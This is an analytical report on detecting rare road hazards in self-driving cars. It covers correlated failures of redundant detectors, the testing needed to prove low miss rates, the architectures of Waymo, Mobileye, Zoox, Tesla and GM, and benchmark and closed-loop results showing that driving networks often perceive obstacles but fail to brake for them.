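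Class-agnostic detection makes the choice between separate detectors and one integrated network less important for solid objects that stand above the road. Clustering can run beside either and will find the same mattress. An integrated network can also gain an anomaly output with little loss of performance on familiar classes. In *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adding one lowered the quality score for those classes from 52.7 to 52.4 on one dataset and from 60.7 to 59.4 on another. A cruder version, which treated unlabelled things as one extra class, lowered the score on the first dataset to 27.0, so the way engineers train the output matters.

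Training on many classes may help a detector find unfamiliar objects, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their detector's features respond to objects in general because it was trained on many varied classes. In *CODA*, the detectors trained on BDD100K did best, and BDD100K had the most classes of the three training sets. If this explanation is right, a network trained only on school buses would be a poor starting point for finding mattresses. But BDD100K also labels some of the things that *CODA* counts as novel, and neither study compared the same detector trained on one class and on many.

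The choice between separate detectors and one network still matters when the car needs to know what an object is. Clustering can detect something large and stationary ahead, but it can't identify it as a school bus with flashing lamps. The choice also matters for flat hazards such as standing water, which has no height to measure and looks much like road. Developers probably have to label standing water and train for it, either with a separate detector or as another output of a shared network.

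## Can detectors back one another up, and can that be proved?

A car that runs lidar clustering beside a trained camera detector has two chances to detect a mattress in its lane. This redundancy is the main safety argument for running several detectors, but it exists only when they can detect the same hazard. In a set of twenty per-hazard detectors, the pedestrian detector can't detect a school bus that the school-bus detector misses. The lorry detector might report the bus as a lorry, but the car still wouldn't wait while children get on or off.

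Whether to add redundancy is therefore a separate choice from whether to use per-hazard detectors or an integrated network. A developer could run two school-bus detectors side by side, or two integrated networks, and either would roughly double the computing.

### The chance that both miss

Suppose two detectors each miss a hazard with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and 1 means that the detectors always miss together. The probability that both miss is

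$$P(\text{both miss})=p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.001 and no correlation, both detectors miss one hazard in a million. With *r* = 0.1, both miss about one in 10,000, so even a small correlation makes joint misses about a hundred times more common. When one detector misses a hazard, the other also misses it about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% if there were no correlation.

Improving the detectors also helps less when their misses are correlated. Cutting *p* to 0.0001 makes a double miss a hundred times rarer if the misses are unrelated, but only about ten times rarer if *r* stays at 0.1.

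Hard scenes alone can produce this much correlation between the detectors' misses. Suppose that one hazard in a hundred appears in thick fog, where each detector misses 10% of hazards, and that neither misses anything in clear weather. Each detector then misses 0.1% of all hazards. If their misses in fog are independent, both miss 1% of the foggy hazards, or one in 10,000 of all hazards. The correlation between their misses is then 0.099.

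Detectors can share other weaknesses. Two networks trained on the same recordings both learn from too few examples of wheelchairs. If annotators overlooked half-hidden children, both networks learn to treat such children as background. Dirt on a lens affects every network that uses that camera. Separate sensors solve only the lens problem, and the colour and thermal pedestrian detectors described earlier both mistook some statues for people despite using different sensors.

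### Twenty-seven programs with the same job

Software engineers tested the assumption that redundant systems fail independently long before cars used neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a voter takes the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this reasoning doesn't apply directly to software, because software failures come from design faults.

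For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on another million and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a reference program that had already run several million tests.

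Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99.03% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than others. Version 8 failed on 323 tests, and version 20, from the other university, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Version 9 shared only two of its 53 failures with programs from the other university. A developer therefore can't assume that failures are equally correlated in every pair.

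Many of the joint failures came from similar mistakes in reasoning. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one point is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, much as fog is for every camera.

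The experiment covered only one problem, with programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of professional experience. It shows that calculations that assume independent failures can greatly overstate the benefit of redundancy, though the researchers don't conclude that redundancy is useless.

### Do separate neural networks fail together?

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, provide some evidence about driving networks. They fine-tuned eleven networks on BDD100K, then added faint noise to 1,000 street images. They computed the noise to fool one network at a time and ran all eleven on the result. The table shows mean average precision when the noise targeted Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

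| Network | Backbone | Clean images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | ResNet-50 | 30.2% | 0.18% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 29.8% | 12.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin | 31.8% | 17.0% |

These were separate networks with their own parameters, so sharing a backbone design was enough for the failure to spread. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, also did badly. Networks that used the transformers PVT and Swin kept about half of their precision. This favours pairing detectors with different backbones, although training on the same dataset may still link their errors.

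Noise computed to fool a network is very different from fog or an unfamiliar vehicle. The scores are also averages over many images, so they don't give the correlation *r* for individual hazards. Measuring *r* would require running two detectors on the same naturally difficult recordings and counting the hazards that both miss.

### Choosing a voting rule

With two detectors, a car can respond when either one reports a hazard or only when both do. With three, it can require two reports. Suppose that each detector misses one hazard in 1,000 and raises a false alarm for one harmless object in 1,000. The table shows what happens per million hazards and per million harmless objects, first with independent errors and then with a correlation of 0.1 between both kinds of error:

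| Rule | Missed hazards, independent | Missed hazards, *r* = 0.1 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either reports | 1 | 101 | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Both report | 1,999 | 1,899 | 1 | 101 |
| Two of three report | 3 | 101 to 303 | 3 | 101 to 303 |

(The last row has ranges because *r* describes pairs, and doesn't determine how often all three detectors fail together.)

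The "either" rule gives the greatest protection against misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. This is a serious drawback because a car passes far more harmless objects than hazards, and detectors for different hazards already share a limit on total false alarms. The "both" rule makes the car miss more hazards than a single detector would. The two-of-three rule reduces both kinds of error but requires a third detector.

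False alarms can also cause crashes. A recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes two collisions in April 2024 involving test vehicles from the robotaxi company Zoox. One vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and the other wrongly anticipated a collision with a motorcycle. In both cases, a motorcycle hit the test vehicle from behind.

A system can also treat disagreement between detectors as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310 and disconnected when their outputs differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. A car on a motorway has no safe response that simple, because stopping there is dangerous. It could slow down gently when one detector reports a hazard and brake hard only when both do.

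### How many encounters would prove it?

Suppose a detector meets *n* hazards in testing and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A developer needs about 3 million encounters without a miss to show that a whole system misses at most one hazard in a million. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. The encounters must be separate, so successive video frames of the same pedestrian count as one.

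Using two channels, each a complete perception path from sensor to list of objects, makes this look far easier. Showing with 95% confidence that each channel misses at most one hazard in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters per channel. If the channels are independent, multiplying the two limits gives a combined miss rate of at most one in a million. But the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%, and raising it to 95% takes about 3,700 encounters per channel.

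At the earlier example's rate of one mattress per 20,000 km, 3,000 encounters take 60 million km of driving, and 3 million take 60 billion km. Developers can stage encounters on a test track or simulate them, but they have to show that the artificial mattresses are as hard to detect as real ones.

The reduction in testing depends entirely on the two channels missing hazards independently, which small tests can't establish. If both channels run on the same 3,000 hazards and *r* = 0.1, they should miss the same hazard only 0.3 times on average, so a test with no double misses would be unsurprising. It would take about 30,000 shared encounters without a double miss to rule out a joint rate above one in 10,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take 3 million, which is the full test that the two channels were supposed to make unnecessary.

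Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for it aren't strong enough either. A developer can still use two channels to make a car safer, but it's hard to justify claiming a particular failure rate for the pair.

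### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, builds one perception channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each channel senses every element of the environment and produces its own full model of the scene. The company has built one development vehicle that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The channels are redundant in the proper sense because both are meant to detect the same hazards.

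In its safety methodology, Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' miss probabilities. Mobileye also uses different methods within a channel. For example, the camera channel can find a vehicle by recognising its appearance or by comparing its position in images from several cameras.

Mobileye uses this argument to justify much less testing. It estimates that each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data, while a system that fuses its sensors early would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* gives a lower figure for a fused system, in the millions of hours. Separate channels also let the car keep driving safely if one fails.

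According to an article on MacSurfer, Mobileye multiplies the error rates of the two channels. If each makes a sensing error less than once in 30,000 hours, this gives one error in about a billion hours. The article's objection is that a situation that confuses one channel may also confuse the other. By the formula above, if each channel has a 1 in 30,000 chance of error per hour and *r* = 0.1, both fail in the same hour about once in 300,000 hours, which is 3,000 times as often as Mobileye's product implies. Even with *r* = 0.001, both fail about once in 29 million hours.

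Different sensors probably make the correlation lower than it would be for two camera networks. A low sun that dazzles a camera has no effect on radar. But heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar, which leaves the second channel relying mostly on radar's coarser data. Both channels may also have trouble detecting the same things, such as a small child mostly hidden behind a parked car.

Colour is a harder problem for the argument. Only the cameras record it, so the car effectively has one channel for hazards that depend on it. Radar and lidar could back up the cameras in detecting a stopped school bus, but not in reading its lamps.

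The product also measures only misses. To get its full benefit, the car has to respond whenever either channel reports a hazard, so it will respond to both channels' false alarms too.

### Zoox's parallel collision check

Zoox backs up its main software with a narrower collision-checking layer. According to its safety case, a structured argument that its robotaxis are safe enough, this layer uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the main system's planned path is safe, and it can intervene if it isn't (Zoox, 2026). Waymo similarly has an onboard validation layer.

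According to a Zoox job posting, *Senior Software Engineer*, the collision avoidance system runs in parallel with the main one and processes raw sensor data. The posting says it combines interpretable geometric algorithms with deep learning to look for obstacles along the car's intended path. kvynlim's *Zoox Perception Stack* (2026), a third-party compilation, divides the backup into a geometric check for anything in the path and a learned "Safety Net". It quotes Zoox's perception director as saying that the Safety Net detects objects in all directions and predicts their movement over a short period.

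Like lidar clustering, a geometric check works without class labels, so it should share fewer errors with a trained detector than a second network would. But the check and the detector both use data from sensors on the same vehicle, so heavy spray could affect both. The check also covers only obstacles, so it wouldn't make the car stop for flashing lamps.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis three weeks before publishing the safety case. In Las Vegas, one of them had driven into the scene of a fire that was still burning, because it did not detect the thick smoke. Smoke isn't a solid obstacle, so the incident is weak evidence that the collision checker does its own job badly, but it does show that a second perception path doesn't automatically detect a hazard that the first one misses.

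For its safety case, Zoox uses simulation and road data to estimate how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, injury and death, and compares the result with human drivers. It doesn't rely on multiplying two detectors' miss rates. Zoox accepts that the mileage estimates can't cover rare collision-avoidance situations, so it has separate simulated tests for those, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a typical human driver.

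*How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zoox has driven 3 million miles and considers this enough for high confidence in its predictions. That may be reasonable for common minor collisions. But even if no deaths occurred in those miles, the 3/*n* rule would only give an upper bound of one death per million miles, while the US average is roughly one per 80 million. Zoox's estimate for fatal crashes must therefore depend mostly on its models. Axios points out that the safety case reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and isn't an independent certification.

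### Checking whether two outputs agree

A car can't know in traffic that both of its networks have missed something, but it can notice when they disagree. Chen and colleagues developed a check that compares an object detector with a segmentation network, which outlines each object. Two outputs match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for instance by 50%. The consistency score combines the matched share of each network's outputs:

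$$C=\frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}}$$

For example, if the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation network reports eight, and six match, the matching shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold triggers an alert.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of networks on clean images and on images with the artificial noise described above. They measured how often a randomly chosen noisy image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one. Every pair exceeded 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

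Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures and the same type of backbone. The noise disrupted both networks but made them report different false objects in different places. Comparing two networks can therefore reveal a failure even when both fail, as long as they fail in different ways. When Chen and colleagues designed noise to make the two outputs agree, the score became less reliable but still separated the images 95% of the time. In a road test with an altered stop sign, the detector missed the sign at 25 m and 20 m, but the segmentation network found it.

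The check would do much less for a mattress that both networks treat as background, because neither reports it and the score doesn't change. Even a disagreement about one pedestrian may go unnoticed, because the score covers the whole image. If the detector reports 20 objects and the segmentation network finds all but one of them, the score is 0.97, higher than the 0.91 that one pair of networks averaged on clean images. To catch single missed hazards, a developer would have to compare the outputs object by object, and would then get an alert for every ordinary disagreement.

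### What the standards require for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but still create a danger, such as a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. A related standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can test known hazardous scenarios directly and improve the design. They have to look for unknown ones by driving on roads, running simulations and using other methods, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

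The number of kinds of hazard that a fleet has recorded exactly once can be used to estimate the chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind. If the fleet has recorded 10,000 hazards and 50 kinds have appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is about 0.5%. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new kind will be, and it applies only where the fleet has been driving. The chance could be considerably higher in another city.

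UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case supported by evidence but lets the developer choose the design and tests. A developer who relies on redundancy has to consider causes that could disable several channels at once. The standard also requires developers to monitor vehicles in service for signs that the safety case's assumptions are wrong.

The developer of a car with two channels could log every hazard that only one of them reported. The log would reveal many misses by one channel but none by both, since a hazard that neither reported would not be logged. Finding those shared misses requires another source, such as a crash, a passenger's complaint or a person reviewing the recordings.

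## Why have developers moved to fewer, larger networks, and where do they stop?

Waymo once relied on separate modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and noticing when a light turns green. In August 2026, it said it had moved away from them because, although small modules were quick to develop, the growing collection became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo now uses a few large networks. It says they make better use of its recordings and computing power because the networks learn from data what matters in a scene, so engineers don't have to guess.

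Separate detectors require retraining and merging, so the maintenance problem is easy to believe. The claim that larger networks also perform better is harder to check because Waymo does not compare its old and new designs on the same recordings. More data, better sensors or newer kinds of network may explain some of the improvement.

Waymo stopped short of using one network for everything. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Engineers have trouble working out why such a system made a decision. Large models also sometimes report things that aren't there, and a car can't get a second answer.

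Waymo has not said what the bar is or how far the end-to-end systems fell short of it. Axios points out that the argument suits Waymo commercially, because strict standards based on years of testing would be harder for newer rivals to meet.

### How Waymo divides the work

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model with three main parts:

- The **sensor fusion encoder** combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with their properties, along with learned features that carry more detail than the list. Waymo built it for fast reactions, for example to someone stepping out from behind a parked car.
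- The **driving VLM**, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned on its own driving data, uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is burning ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
- The **world decoder** uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do, draw a map and generate possible paths for the car.

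In the school-bus example, the encoder's learned features could tell the decoder about the flashing lamps.

During training, error signals flow back from the decoder into the other two parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov therefore treats "end-to-end" as a training method that still allows a network to have separate parts, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Engineers can also test each part on its own, for example by checking whether the encoder listed every object in a scene.

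The VLM is slower than the encoder. Waymo says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and judge positions poorly on their own, so the VLM only supplies hints. Its slowness limits how much it can help with a sudden hazard. If a mattress falls off a lorry 30 m ahead, a car travelling at 100 km/h has about one second to react.

The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo uses it as a "teacher" and trains a smaller "student" network to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. Waymo says the student keeps the teacher's superior performance, but it gives no figures for rare hazards, which also appear least often in the student's training.

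A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block one that risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it also says that the model's readable list of objects makes validation possible and that the world decoder produces signals for validation. If the layer depends on that list, it can stop the car from hitting a pedestrian on the list, but not a mattress that the encoder missed. It is unclear from Waymo's two accounts whether the layer has any perception of its own, as Zoox's collision checker does.

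Waymo also reports a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. Even if this figure is right, it describes the whole service, including the sensors, the maps and the choice of where to operate, so it doesn't measure how much the validation layer or the VLM contributes.

### The case for a single network

According to Axios, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further than Waymo towards end-to-end driving. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says that Tesla's older modular software was much easier to debug, but writing human values into code proved very difficult. A programmer would have to specify, for instance, how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room, whereas a network can learn this from how people drive.

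According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network that turns camera input into driving controls. Wayve also trains a single network for the whole driving task and argues that this network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Both companies expect simple designs to outperform complex ones as data and computing power grow, as has often happened elsewhere in AI.

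This approach is attractive for rare hazards because the network can learn from recordings of drivers steering around a mattress, without anyone having to list mattresses as a class or draw boxes around them. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* reports that early operating experience suggests such networks handle rare situations. But much of that experience comes from cars with a human supervisor, who can correct a mistake before it causes a crash.

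Waymo's model probably differs less from Tesla's and Wayve's than the companies claim, according to Understanding AI. Without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would look much like the other two. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and the company has described an emergency reflex that could use data from additional sensors. Wayve has published few details, so it is unclear how much the sub-system resembles Waymo's encoder.

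General Motors uses a design it calls compound AI, which is close to Waymo's. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes shared encoders that feed both perception decoders and a path generator. The decoders produce readable object tracks and maps, which the path generator uses alongside the encoders' features. Guardrails then check the path against physical limits, drivable space and safety margins. In training, the system can also use the tracks and maps to penalise paths that would hit detected objects.

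Agarwal, who directs this work at GM, compares compound AI with modular and end-to-end systems. He says modular systems need little data and are easy to inspect but adapt poorly to new situations, while end-to-end systems have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. He adds that guardrails make an end-to-end network safer, but it remains hard to inspect and still needs a lot of data. These judgements are plausible, but he gives no test results for them. He describes compound AI as GM's approach to 99% of everyday driving and leaves the long tail to separate research.

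Waymo and GM have therefore stopped at nearly the same point. Both train most of the system together, keep readable perception outputs, and check the planned path separately. Neither company describes keeping a separate network for each hazard.

### Mobileye's argument about rare situations

Mobileye, which builds two separate perception channels for redundancy, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that more driving data will solve the long tail of rare situations. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) considers a network that learns by imitating recorded drivers.

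Their argument starts from the observation that several actions can be correct, but a recording contains only one. One driver behind a slow lorry overtakes, while another waits. Even after the network has learned that both are equally likely, each new recording pushes its parameters towards what that driver did. These pushes cancel out on average but leave some random drift.

Rare situations also provide few training examples. A situation with probability *p* appears about *pT* times in *T* examples. If it has one correct response, those examples all push the network in the same direction, and their combined signal is proportional to *pT*.

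The random pushes from common situations grow more slowly, in proportion to the square root of *T*. In a network whose inputs have *d* dimensions, only a fraction of about 1/√*d* of each push affects the direction that the rare situation needs. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}}=p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network learns the rare situation reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes

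$$T\approx\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

examples. Suppose *d* is 1,000. A situation that makes up one example in 10,000 takes about 100,000 examples to learn, 10 of which show it. A situation that makes up one in a million takes a billion examples, 1,000 of which show it. So the second situation is a hundred times rarer but needs 10,000 times as much data.

The last step adds up all the rare situations. Suppose the *i*-th most common one has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^β, where a smaller β means a heavier tail. If ε is the share of driving that consists of situations the network hasn't learned yet, then

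$$T\propto \varepsilon^{-2\beta/(\beta-1)}$$

With β = 2, halving ε takes 16 times as much data. With β = 1.25, it takes 1,024 times as much.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite the Chinchilla law, which comes from research on language models, for the claim that error falls no faster than *T* to the power −0.1, where *T* is the amount of training data. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% would then take at least 10²⁰ times as much data. That factor is extremely sensitive to the exponent. The Chinchilla paper's own fit for training data had an exponent of about −0.28, which would reduce the factor to about 14 million. The paper measured how well models predict text, so neither number is a forecast for cars.

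A more important limitation of the mathematical model is that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give each rare situation its own arbitrary correct answer, so learning one doesn't help with any other. Real hazards have more in common, so a network that has learned to steer around a mattress has probably learned something useful about a sofa. The model excludes this benefit, which is the main reason to train one network on many hazards.

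They also describe the slow learning as a limit on the information in the data, but their derivation covers only one common way of training a network. In their model, every rare situation has a fixed answer, so a program that stored its examples could give the right answer after encountering the situation once.

### How developers can get more from rare examples

Pre-training is one reply to Mobileye. A network that has already learned from a huge collection of images or text has useful features before it ever sees a mattress in the road, and Waymo's VLM relies on this. The evidence from driving is mixed. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, compared entries to a driving benchmark and concluded that extra training datasets clearly helped systems built on VLMs but barely helped another type. Yet AutoVLA, which used two extra datasets, scored lower (7.556) than HMVLM (7.736), which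 used none. Both are based on the same VLM but differ in other ways, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the extra data.

Simulation can also help by making rare situations more common in training. By Mobileye's own formula, making a situation ten times as frequent cuts the data needed to learn it by a factor of a hundred. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* describes a common two-phase method. The network first learns to imitate human drivers, then trains on recorded and simulated rare situations through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. Reinforcement learning also helps when several actions are correct, since the reward can accept any safe one. The benefit depends on a well-chosen reward and on simulations that resemble real hazards closely enough.

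Developers can also change how a network learns from a single recording. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to propose 64 paths. In each example, it corrects only the proposal closest to the path the driver took, so a reasonable alternative doesn't count as an error in that step.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that end-to-end learning can work, but they object to the strategy of just collecting more data. Their argument also gives a good reason to train on object labels, because whether a mattress is present usually has one correct answer, even when the driver has several good options. But one network with many outputs can use those labels just as well as twenty separate detectors can.

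### A benchmark of rare situations

WOD-E2E, which Waymo released in 2025, tests whether end-to-end networks choose good paths in rare situations. It contains 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long and recorded by eight cameras. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but segments of that number and length would total about 22 hours. The situations include flooded roads, animals, furniture, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the road.

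Waymo found the segments by applying rules and a language model to its driving logs. In one set of about 6.4 million miles, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then kept about 30% of those, which gives the figure of under 0.03% of driving. Many of the rules depend on objects that Waymo's software had already detected, so the benchmark may contain too few hazards the software missed entirely.

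For each segment, a trained rater picks the moment when the car has to make an important decision. Another program generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. The rater chooses three from a shortlist and scores each from 0 to 10, taking off two points for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one path must be good.

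The benchmark then compares the network's path with those three, both three and five seconds ahead. A path gets the rater's full score *s* if it stays within a set distance of a rated path. Beyond that, the score falls quickly:

$$s\times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\,0)}$$

Here *m* is the larger of two ratios, one forward and one sideways, each of which divides the network's distance from the rated path by the allowed distance. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the allowed forward distance is 4 m at three seconds and 7.2 m at five. A path that is 5 m too far forward at three seconds scores 5.6 instead of 10. The benchmark uses the best match among the three rated paths, averages the scores at the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

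These rules are lenient in ways that matter for safety. A car could stop 7 m beyond the best-rated path at the five-second mark and still get full marks there, even if that meant hitting the vehicle it should have stopped behind. And because no path can score below 4, the scores don't show how bad the worst paths are. An average of 8.1 could mean that nearly every path was decent, or that four in five scored 9.1 and one in five got the minimum.

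Waymo's baseline, a fine-tuned Gemini model, scored 7.53 on the hidden test set. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 with a system based on a vision-language model. Sun and colleagues reached 8.110 without a language model or object labels. Their network projects each proposed path into the camera images and examines the areas the car would drive through before ranking the proposals. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reached 8.135, the highest published score found. It adds a small controller to Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. The controller adjusts how strongly the written reasoning affects the path.

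The gaps between these systems are small. On a similar internal test, Xu and colleagues raised the baseline's score by only 0.08 by giving it images from all directions. The average also obscures weaker results on the hardest scenes. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.060 overall but 7.251 on the "Spotlight" group of scenes, hand-picked as challenging.

These scores are also close to what the original drives would get. *MindVLA-U1* (2026) reports a score of 8.13 for the recorded paths on the validation set and attributes them to a human driver, although Waymo took the segments from both human and automated driving. The networks' scores come from the test set, so the comparison doesn't show that the best networks now match people in rare situations. One version of the paper's model scored 8.20 on the validation set but 7.87 on the test set, where more scenes require urgent stopping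 or yielding.

A good score also doesn't show that the network detected the hazard. Suppose the car ahead steers around a mattress and the network copies it. The path would score well even if the network treated the mattress as part of the road. The network also receives its own car's motion over the previous four seconds. Waymo asked raters to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react, so that motion may show that the car is braking.

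### Does the network respond to what it sees?

WOD-E2E is an open-loop test, meaning the network proposes a path but the car in the recording never follows it. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the path and the simulator renders new images from its new position, so the network's mistakes affect the situations it must handle next.

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) turns real nuScenes recordings into closed-loop crash tests. It moves another vehicle into the car's way, so that the two will collide in about four seconds unless the car reacts. The other vehicle is either standing still, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. The test covered two end-to-end networks, UniAD and VAD, which both report objects as well as a path. The table shows how often the car crashed:

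| What chose the path | Stationary vehicle | Head-on | From the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD's network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with a correction step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| Simple braking rule using UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| VAD's network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with a correction step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple braking rule using VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

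The braking rule stops the car when either network detects an object less than two seconds ahead, in a corridor 4 m wide. This prevented most crashes with a stationary vehicle, so perception was not the main problem. At 5 to 25 m, UniAD detected the stationary vehicle at least 97% of the time, but it often planned a path that did not account for the detection.

The correction step adjusts the planned path to avoid space that the network expects to be occupied. UniAD normally includes this step, so the first row makes the system look worse than it is. The step helped a lot with stationary vehicles, but it sometimes steered the car into the obstacle instead. The braking rule can't avoid a head-on collision, because it only brakes. The test doesn't penalise unnecessary braking, which a rule this simple would probably cause in ordinary traffic.

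Both networks are now old, and *NeuroNCAP* couldn't simulate pedestrians or rain. However, *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in Alpamayo 1.5, the model behind the best published WOD-E2E score. In simulated tests with stationary obstacles in the vehicle's lane, the path the model proposed ran into the obstacle in 58.1% of cases.

To find out whether the model had detected the obstacles, researchers created pairs of scenes that were identical except for the obstacle and trained a simple program to tell them apart using the model's internal visual features. The program scored 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is always right. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away, the model produced paths that hit it.

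The problem was worse in closed loop, where the model replans repeatedly as it drives. Cercola and colleagues put a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead in 24 reconstructed drives, and the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about a quarter to about four-fifths. When the model was 8 to 24 m from the vehicle, it could still have stopped with gentle braking of no more than 1.4 m/s². In another test, a car already ahead in the recording stopped. The model needed to brake in 24 of those scenes, and it hit the car in 13 of them. It slowed by only about 2 m/s compared with the same drive without the stop.

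The model's forward motion depended much more on its recent speed than on what the cameras showed. Removing the record of its past motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because any sensible plan depends on the car's current speed. In a better test, a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead was turned sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m.

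This failure rarely shows up in ordinary recordings, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle fast enough to need hard braking. In 273 recorded moments with a stationary object ahead, mostly cars parked at the kerb, only 2.5% of the model's paths overlapped the object. Ordinary closed-loop scenes are also easier. In Seo and Joa's simulations, the unmodified model completed 252 of 300 drives without causing a collision or leaving the road, and their controller raised this to 262. They ran each drive once, so some of the difference may be chance.

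### Making the path depend on perception

Other researchers have tried to stop networks from simply continuing the car's past motion. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues blame designs that mix the car's speed into the scene features too early. Their network has one branch that plans from the scene, using map-like features that exclude the car's motion, and another that relies mostly on that motion. A third part combines the two plans.

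On nuScenes, Tang and colleagues' network had an average path error of 0.47 m, compared with 0.61 m for VAD, and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.28%. These scores are weak evidence that the network relies more on information about the road. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input left such nuScenes scores almost unchanged. Tang and colleagues also used a closed-loop simulator, which is a better test of their idea.

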